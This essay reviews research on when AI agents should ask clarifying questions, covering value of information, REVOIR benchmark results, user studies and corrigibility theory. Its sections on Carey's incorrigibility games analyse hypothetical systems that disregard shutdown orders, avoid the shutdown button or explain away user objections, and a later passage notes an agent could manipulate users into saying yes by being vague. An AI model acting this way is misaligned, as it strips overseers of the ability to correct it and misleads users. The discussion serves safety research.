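REVOIR's first test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with several film and television versions. A second language model, given the intended meaning, played the user, and a third graded the answers from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version of REVOIR that chose questions by expected information gain, the expected change in belief. The table shows results for both versions with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, at the tightest and loosest limits on message length.

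| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without asking | 0 | 0.495 |
| Value of information, tight limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| Information gain, tight limit | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Value of information, loose limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, loose limit | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary step-by-step prompting | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Model that has seen the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

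With a loose limit, the information-gain version asked 3.5 more questions and gave slightly worse answers. It kept asking while it could still become more certain, whether or not more certainty would improve its answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, choosing questions by information gain or by a fixed uncertainty threshold came close to REVOIR's correctness but took 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

Information gain does measure how much a question reduces uncertainty. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), people compared pairs of questions, and in 153 of 200 pairs they judged that the question with the higher information gain would reduce uncertainty more. The comparison didn't cover which question would lead to a better decision.

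The differences in correctness are small. Ordinary prompting did nearly as well as REVOIR while asking a similar number of questions. A method that took a majority vote among 20 attempts did slightly better (0.564), but it processed more than three times as much text as REVOIR at its loosest limit.

REVOIR had a larger lead in its second test, where an agent prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 58.8% of preferences for user types it had seen examples of and 56.0% for new types. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Part of REVOIR's lead came from the examples in its prompt. Without them, it satisfied about 50% of preferences, almost the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions as that agent.

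More reasoning did not reliably produce better decisions about asking. With ordinary prompting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its correctness rose and fell without a clear trend. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to work on its answer, not to decide whether to ask. Asking less isn't a fault in itself, but REVOIR asked more and gave better answers, so at least some of the questions the model didn't ask under ordinary prompting had value.

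Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided questions in another way, by covering several meanings in one answer. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. A list that covers every likely meaning can make a question worthless, because it includes the right answer whichever meaning the user intended. But the grading didn't penalise length, and a user who wanted one name might have preferred a short question to a long list.

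### When a correction can replace a question

An agent that can't undo its action must get any useful information beforehand. If the user can look at the result and ask for changes, the agent can also act on its best guess and fix it if necessary. Asking first is then worthwhile only if it works better than guessing and fixing.

Suppose the assistant deletes the folder of duplicate files by moving it to a recycle bin, and a user who needs the files always notices and restores them. The inconvenience leaves this user with a utility of 5, compared with 8 if the assistant had archived the folder, so the loss under dissent, L, is 3 instead of 98. If asking a question lowers utility by 0.5, the assistant should delete without asking whenever ε is below 0.5/3, or about 17%, compared with 0.51% when deletion was permanent.

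If restoring the files took no effort, the user would end up with 8, the same as if the assistant had archived them. Deleting would then be at least as good as archiving under both hypotheses, so asking would be worth nothing, however unsure the assistant was. The user would still supply the missing information, but only when the assistant guessed wrong.

REVOIR includes this plan in its calculation, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it by letting the simulated user reject an answer and explain what was wrong. The figures are again for Llama-3.1-8B, and those for the first two methods use the loosest limit on message length.

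| Method | Questions if the first answer is final | Questions if the user can correct it | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Information gain | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary prompting | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions, and the total of questions and corrections also fell, from 5.6 to 3.9. At the tightest limit, its questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but with corrections the total was 2.2. When Claude Haiku 4.5 expected corrections, it almost stopped asking questions under every method except the one based on information gain.

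The simulated users were language models that compared every answer with the intended request. Nine people checked a sample of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user's verdict in 72 of 89 cases. Most disagreements were over the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. People would have accepted 10 of them, so real users might make fewer corrections. REVOIR kept its advantage when a fifth of the simulated user's replies were unhelpful, such as "just go with your best guess".

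Correction is a much weaker substitute for asking if people don't notice mistakes. If one user in ten fails to restore the files before the bin empties, L rises from 3 to 12.5, and the assistant should ask once ε reaches 4%. If four in ten fail, L rises to 41 and that threshold falls to about 1.2%.

### What real people do after a question

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Each person saw three responses, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling a lock installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half got a response straight away.

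People who got no questions accepted 39% of the faulty responses unchanged, while those who had answered questions accepted 52%. The second group also spent less time reading each response (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and reported more satisfaction with the assistant.

Some of this difference is the benefit of asking. The assistant used people's answers to match their preferences, so they had fewer reasons to request changes, and they also accepted more of the correct responses. More directly, people pointed out the planted mistake in 38% of faulty responses without questions and 30% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison among responses with questions is stronger evidence. People pointed out 37% of mistakes in parts of the plan that the assistant hadn't asked about, but only 23% in parts that it had. They seem to have checked a topic less carefully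 when they had just discussed it with the assistant.

A question that makes the user less watchful changes the payoffs of the agent's actions, so asking can do harm even when the answer takes no time or effort to get. Suppose 10% of an assistant's responses contain a mistake that loses 20 if nobody catches it, and a question raises the chance of missing it by 13 percentage points, the full difference in acceptance. The question then adds an expected loss of 0.26, which neither Dong and colleagues' agent nor REVOIR would count.

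### What usage data can show

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 everyday programming sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, users objected to the result, reported a failure or asked for a correction. Some of those corrections might have been unnecessary if the agent had asked first. Others concern bugs, or wishes the user formed only after seeing the result, and no earlier question would have prevented them.

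Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers one product, the coding agent Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. The most common was offering a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), requesting missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval (11%).

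Claude Code asks more often as tasks become more complex, which suggests, as Anthropic also thinks, that it asks more when it is less certain. But being uncertain doesn't necessarily make a question worth asking. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures.

An agent's reason for stopping gives a little more information about whether its question was worth asking. An agent without a password can't log in, so asking for one almost certainly changes what it does next. Offering the user two approaches could be worth a lot, or nothing if the user would have been equally happy with either. Counting the offers doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither does counting how often users choose the second approach, since the agent might have chosen it anyway.

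To measure the value of a question, researchers would need to know what the agent would have done without an answer and how much worse the result would have been. An agent could record its intended action before each question, which would show how often answers changed the plan. Even if 1,000 answers changed nothing, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and if each change avoided a loss of 98, a question could be worth 0.29. A trial that withheld a random sample of low-risk questions and let the agent act on its best guess would also measure the loss, including any corrections users had to make afterwards.

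## When the calculated zero is wrong

An agent whose probabilities are wrong can skip a question that is worth asking. If the assistant believes there is only a 0.1% chance (ε) that the user needs the files, it deletes the folder of duplicates because it values an answer at less than the 0.5 it would lose by asking. But if 1% of users like this one actually need the files, a perfect answer is worth 0.98, and the assistant forgoes a net 0.48 per folder on average, or 480 over 1,000 folders.

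The opposite mistake does about as much damage in this case. An assistant that believes ε is 1% when the true rate is 0.1% will ask every time and lose about 0.40 per folder. But a needless question never loses more than 0.5, while the loss from skipping a question grows with the true rate and reaches 4.4 per folder at 5%. An assistant that asks too much can also discover its error, because 1,000 replies will turn up about one needed folder instead of the ten it expected. An assistant that never asks gets no such evidence unless users complain.

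An agent can allow for errors in its own estimate, but only errors it can imagine. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that its estimate of 0.1% is right, and a 10% chance that it has misjudged this kind of folder and the true rate is 5%. The average is 0.59%, just above the 0.51% limit, so it should ask.

### Mistakes that every hypothesis shares

Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses about why a user wants to clean up a disk, either to make it tidier or to free up space. Deleting the duplicates is best under both, so ε is zero, and asking which one is true is worth nothing. But both hypotheses assume that nobody has a use for a duplicate. Neither allows for a user involved in a lawsuit, who might have to keep every copy. This is a *misspecification*, a fault in the agent's model. The hypotheses agree because they contain the same assumption, so their agreement is no evidence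 that the assumption is right.

Bayes' rule can't repair the omission, because it only reweights the hypotheses that the agent already has, and one that starts at zero stays at zero. If each warning from the user is nine times as likely when the user needs the files, and mistakes are independent, five warnings are enough to raise a one-in-a-million prior past the 2% switching point. With a prior of zero, the assistant would have to treat every warning as a mistake, however many it received, because neither of its hypotheses offers another explanation.

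An agent can also consider the right hypothesis but misread the evidence for it. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL, is an earlier name for assistance games. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes an AI system convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user begs for chocolate, the system may decide that the user is biased against admitting to such plain tastes. If it thinks that vanilla lovers ask for chocolate as often as chocolate lovers do, the request doesn't change its belief. It will then calculate, consistently with that assumption, that asking the user about ice cream is worth nothing.

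### When an answer can't correct the agent

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, uses small games to show how a programming error can affect an agent that learns what people want. A person knows whether a parameter θ is 0 or 1, and the AI system initially assigns equal probability to each value. The system can take a safe option or a gamble. In 10% of cases, a programmer has put the wrong sign in the system's reward function, and the system has no information about this.

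| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble, true payoff | 2 | −50 |
| Gamble, as the faulty system calculates it | 2 | 54 |

For a system without the error, learning θ is worth 0.5, because it can then take the gamble when θ is 0. The faulty system calculates that learning θ is worth nothing, since it prefers the gamble either way. In one sense this is correct, because telling it θ would not change what it does. Somebody has to stop it to avoid the loss of 50. Even if the person always manages to communicate θ, the game is worth at most −1.05 on average, because the faulty system still gambles when θ is 1.

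Carey next lets the person tell the system to shut down, and a shutdown is worth 0. This doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty system expects at least 2 from carrying on. If programmers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe option and shut down any system that gambles anyway, for an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the system can avoid the situation in which the person can shut it down.

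Programmers might try rewarding the system for shutting down. If the reward is large, systems that work properly will shut down too, and nobody gains anything. The programmers could instead match the reward to what the system expects to get by carrying on, but then even a trivial benefit from avoiding the shutdown button will make a faulty system avoid it.

A trial period may not reveal this kind of fault. Carey describes a system that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same label. While it watches a person repeatedly choose the good action, it predicts that label correctly every time, but once it acts alone, it always takes the bad action.

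The proofs that such agents accept correction assume that the agents' posterior is correct, but Carey points out that a faulty system's posterior needn't move towards the truth. So Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works despite large errors elsewhere in the system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) changes the agent's objective instead. It proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five of the paper's criteria for accepting correction across a class of problems. That class includes problems where the agent can tamper with its own reward. The paper therefore gives the agent several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

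### Would a broader prior solve the problem?

One reply is that designers should give the agent so many hypotheses that the truth must be among them. Rohin Shah doubted that anyone could guarantee this, and thought this was the point of Carey's paper. In the same discussion, michaelcohen could imagine, without much confidence, an efficient algorithm that approximates an agent whose prior includes the truth.

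In theory, a set of hypotheses can be extremely broad. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent whose hypotheses could include roughly every world that a computer program could approximate. They consider it innocuous to assume that a set this large contains the truth. Their agent plans for the worst case among its most probable hypotheses and sometimes lets a mentor choose for it. They prove that the agent can be made very unlikely to cause a type of event that has never happened before, even if its designers didn't know which events to worry about.

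Considering so many hypotheses takes a lot of computation, and Cohen and Hutter can't ensure that an agent could calculate its posterior in practice. Carey expects that real systems would need many shortcuts, and each one could introduce another error.

A very broad prior also gives most hypotheses very little weight. In one standard scheme, a hypothesis's weight halves with each extra bit in the program that describes it. If all the dissenting hypotheses together have a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, the ε × L bound rules out asking a question that reduces the payoff by 0.5 unless a wrong action could lose more than about 560 trillion. The agent could still learn from an objection after acting, but it wouldn't calculate that asking beforehand was worthwhile.

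Breadth also doesn't ensure that the agent interprets people correctly, which was Shah's other objection. michaelcohen agreed this was a problem but wasn't convinced it was prohibitively hard. Designers would also have to ensure that the agent understood people's wishes fairly well by the time it stopped learning. Shah thought "fairly well" could be enough, since a household robot doesn't need the best possible cleaning schedule as long as it cleans regularly.

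### Asking in unfamiliar situations

An agent that asked before every action would not have to rely on its own estimates, but *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that a household robot that asked before touching each couch cushion would be practically useless. Researchers have therefore looked for other rules for when an agent should ask.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that asks when a situation is unlike those it has already asked about. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe. Small risks add up, so a 0.1% risk at each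 of 1,000 steps leaves about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

The agent never observes the payoffs and doesn't need to estimate them. It is judged by how far its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below the mentor's, so the result is less reassuring when the mentor is less safe.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that no method works in general. If the possible situations fall into many sections, and advice about one reveals nothing about the others, an agent that seldom asks has to guess in most sections and will often guess wrong. In the worst case, if the share of decisions it asks about shrinks toward zero, it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

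To get a positive result, they need two main assumptions:

- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The difference in risk is at most some constant times the distance between the two situations. They call this *local generalization*.
- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows, and the class is simple enough to learn in ordinary problems where no mistake is catastrophic.

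The agent keeps a collection of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's past answers. At each step, it has a small chance of asking the mentor, which helps it update the weights. Otherwise, it picks a policy and looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the action that this policy now recommends. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor.

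As the number of steps grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and the share of decisions it asks about both approach zero. To see why, suppose that situations differ in only one respect, measured from 0 to 1, and that the agent will take a million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proof works with these quantities:

| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Distance at which a situation counts as unfamiliar | 0.0001 |
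| Questions needed to cover the whole range | 10,000 |
| Questions asked at random | 100,000 |
| Wrong actions | 100 |
| Extra risk from each wrong action | 0.0001 |
| Total extra risk | 1% |

The agent makes few mistakes, and each one adds little risk because it happens close to a situation where the mentor took the same action. Covering the range takes far fewer questions than there are steps, and the share of random questions also falls as the number of steps rises. Over a trillion steps, the agent would ask about 1% of the time instead of about 10%, with an extra risk of about 0.01%.

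The rate of asking declines much more slowly when situations differ in more ways. With ten dimensions instead of one, the agent asks at about 72% of a million steps under the same formula. The rate still approaches zero in theory, but it can stay high for a very long time. These figures come from a worst-case bound, and an agent might need far fewer questions in practice.

An agent with a job to do must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent can't tell which is which without help. They prove that, under similar assumptions, an agent with a mentor can bring both its average shortfall in reward and its rate of asking towards zero. They measure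 the shortfall against what the mentor would have achieved from the same starting point, so an agent can't score well by doing irreversible damage and then acting as well as possible in what remains.

The agent's measure of similarity can still mislead it. If it compares folders by name, size and file type, a folder of tax records that is evidence in a lawsuit will look just like last year's tax folder, which the user was happy to delete. Local generalization doesn't hold for that measure, so the guarantee doesn't either. The rule can also lead the agent to ask worthless questions, for example about a new kind of folder in which every file is empty.

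### Asking when plausible models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that tries to act as a particular person would. The agent has many models of that person and takes a model seriously only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and every likelier one, where α is a parameter.

The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action, and asks with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives the user a 90% chance of deleting a folder and a 10% chance of archiving it, and another gives 60% and 40%. The agent deletes the folder with 60% probability, archives it with 10% and asks with 30%. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask.

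Cohen and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The agent had about half a million models of how an employee chooses features such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star. A client left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked the employee an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients needed a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the agent consulted the employee on roughly 4% of recommendations.

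The agent asks when its models make different predictions, and each answer counts against the models that predicted badly, so questions become rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove this, and they prove that the true model is very likely to stay among those the agent takes seriously if α is small enough. They also prove that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the agent in charge. However, their upper limit on the number of questions is very loose. If every model in the travel example starts with equal weight, the limit is around 10⁵⁰ questions, far more than the 32,768 steps in the run.

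All of these results assume that the true model is in the set, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic. If every model contains the same mistake, the models won't differ on that point, and the agent won't ask.

The rule gives improbable hypotheses more influence than an expected-value calculation would, but it doesn't depend on the stakes. In the folder example with ε = 0.1%, the agent has one model of a user who would delete the folder and another of a user who would archive it. If α is 0.01%, the agent takes both models seriously and asks every time, even though asking loses 0.5 and the answer is worth only 0.098. If α is 1%, it disregards the second model and never asks, even if a wrong deletion would lose a million.

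### Random checks

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks some questions at random to learn which policies match the mentor. Random questions could also test an assistant that normally decides whether to ask by calculating the value of an answer. Suppose the assistant asks about a random 1% of the folders that it would otherwise have deleted without asking. This adds 0.005 per folder to the cost, and after 30,000 such folders the assistant has 300 replies.

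The chance that two or more of the 300 users will say they need the files is only about 4% if the true rate is 0.1%, as the assistant believes, but about 80% if the true rate is 1%. Two such replies are therefore a fairly good sign that the assistant should have been asking. Asking the 300 questions loses about 121 in total if the true rate is 0.1%. If it is 1%, asking them gains 144, and asking about each later folder gains another 0.48.

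The table compares how the four rules would handle three folders.

| Folder | Positive net value | Unfamiliar situation | Disagreement between models | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with a correctly estimated doubt of 0.1% | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Asks if α is 0.1% or less | Asks 1% of the time |
| New kind of folder, but every hypothesis favours deleting | Doesn't ask | Asks | Doesn't ask | Asks 1% of the time |
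| Looks familiar, but every hypothesis shares a mistake | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Asks 1% of the time |

The agent is right not to ask about the first folder if the penalty for asking is 0.5. For the last folder, only a random check could reveal the mistake, because the agent's hypotheses and its measure of similarity don't affect which folders are chosen at random. Even then, an agent with a missing hypothesis might explain the reply away, so a person or a separate program should count how often users object.

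Random checks are poor protection against rare disasters. If one deletion in a million is catastrophic, 300 checks will almost certainly miss it. An agent could combine several of these rules, as Plaut and colleagues' agent does, but every extra question takes time and may make the user less attentive to the next one.

### When permission changes the payoff

So far, the reply has mattered only as evidence about which action is best, but it can also change which actions are acceptable. Someone who walks into a neighbour's house without permission is trespassing, even if the neighbour would have said yes if asked.

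Some philosophers think consent is a state of mind, such as an intention to allow something, while others think a person has to communicate it. If consent is a state of mind, an assistant that correctly predicts the user's willingness may have little to gain by asking. But if people must communicate consent, asking can matter even when the assistant is certain what the user will say.

Suppose the assistant is certain that the user doesn't need the files and would agree to delete them. Let w be the loss from deleting someone's files without permission. Deleting without asking is worth 10 − w, and asking first is worth 10 − 0.5. The assistant should ask if w is more than 0.5, although it already knows what the reply will be.

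The zero condition no longer settles the matter because it assumes that asking leaves the payoffs unchanged. Let V* be the value of the best action when the agent has asked, including any effect of the reply on what is acceptable. Then

Net value of asking = (E[V(b′)] − V(b)) + E[V*(b′) − V(b′)] − c

The first bracket is the value of information. Even when it is zero, the second term can be large.

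A designer might instead forbid the assistant from deleting anything until the user agrees, however large the benefit. Without asking, the assistant can only archive the folder, which is worth 8. If the user is certain to agree, asking lets it delete the folder, which is worth 10, so asking is worth 2 before subtracting the burden of asking.

People sometimes refuse even when they have no use for the files, which slightly changes the calculation. If 3% of users would refuse and the assistant would then archive the folder, asking first is worth 9.94 before subtracting the burden of asking. If w is more than 0.56, the assistant should ask. It must also be willing to accept a refusal. An agent that will delete the folder whatever the user says isn't really asking for permission, and deleting files after a refusal is usually worse than deleting them without asking.

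Being consulted can matter to people even when nobody needs their permission. A town's residents might resent a new clinic they would have chosen themselves, just because the land trust announced it without asking them. If being consulted is worth h to them whatever they say, asking them is worthwhile when h exceeds the cost. For duplicate files, h may well be negative, since many people would rather not hear about them.

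Counting a yes as an endorsement is also risky because it can give the assistant a reason to be vague. Suppose the assistant is sure that the files aren't needed. If it lists every file, 80% of users will agree to delete them, and asking is worth 9.6 before its cost. If it describes the folder vaguely, 99% will agree, and asking is worth 9.98.

If the word "yes" itself raises the payoff, an agent benefits from getting people to say it. An answer the agent can already predict carries no information, and its posteriors average out to its prior, but both points concern only the reply's value as evidence. Because the agent can still gain by steering people towards "yes", the added payoff should depend on whether the person understood the request and was free to refuse.

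### What developers' rules say about asking

The October 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), tells the assistant to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is close to the zero condition, because an action that is best under every reasonable assumption isn't sensitive to them. The Model Spec also treats mistakes in carrying out a task as a separate risk, which the assistant can reduce by controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty.

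OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models working as agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects. An agent could follow this advice by archiving a folder instead of deleting it. But the agent has to judge which actions depend on its assumptions, and it may not notice an assumption that all its hypotheses share.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should ask for clarification in cases of "genuine ambiguity". They also consider it a fault to ask more often than necessary during simple agentic tasks. Ambiguity is not quite the right test for whether an answer has value, since the request to book a trip was ambiguous but the train was best under every interpretation.

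Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they think rules make most sense when errors would be very serious, when an individual's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people a reason to manipulate the model. They therefore say Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight even if it is confident in its own reasoning, because imperfect training may have given it mistaken views or harmful values without anyone noticing. If Anthropic genuinely tells it to pause or stop, Claude should comply regardless of how much it thinks the correction is worth, though it can say so if it disagrees.

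The constitution also gives weight to people's authority over their own affairs. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can raise its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way. That authority has limits, since under the constitution Claude should avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm even if someone requests or permits them.
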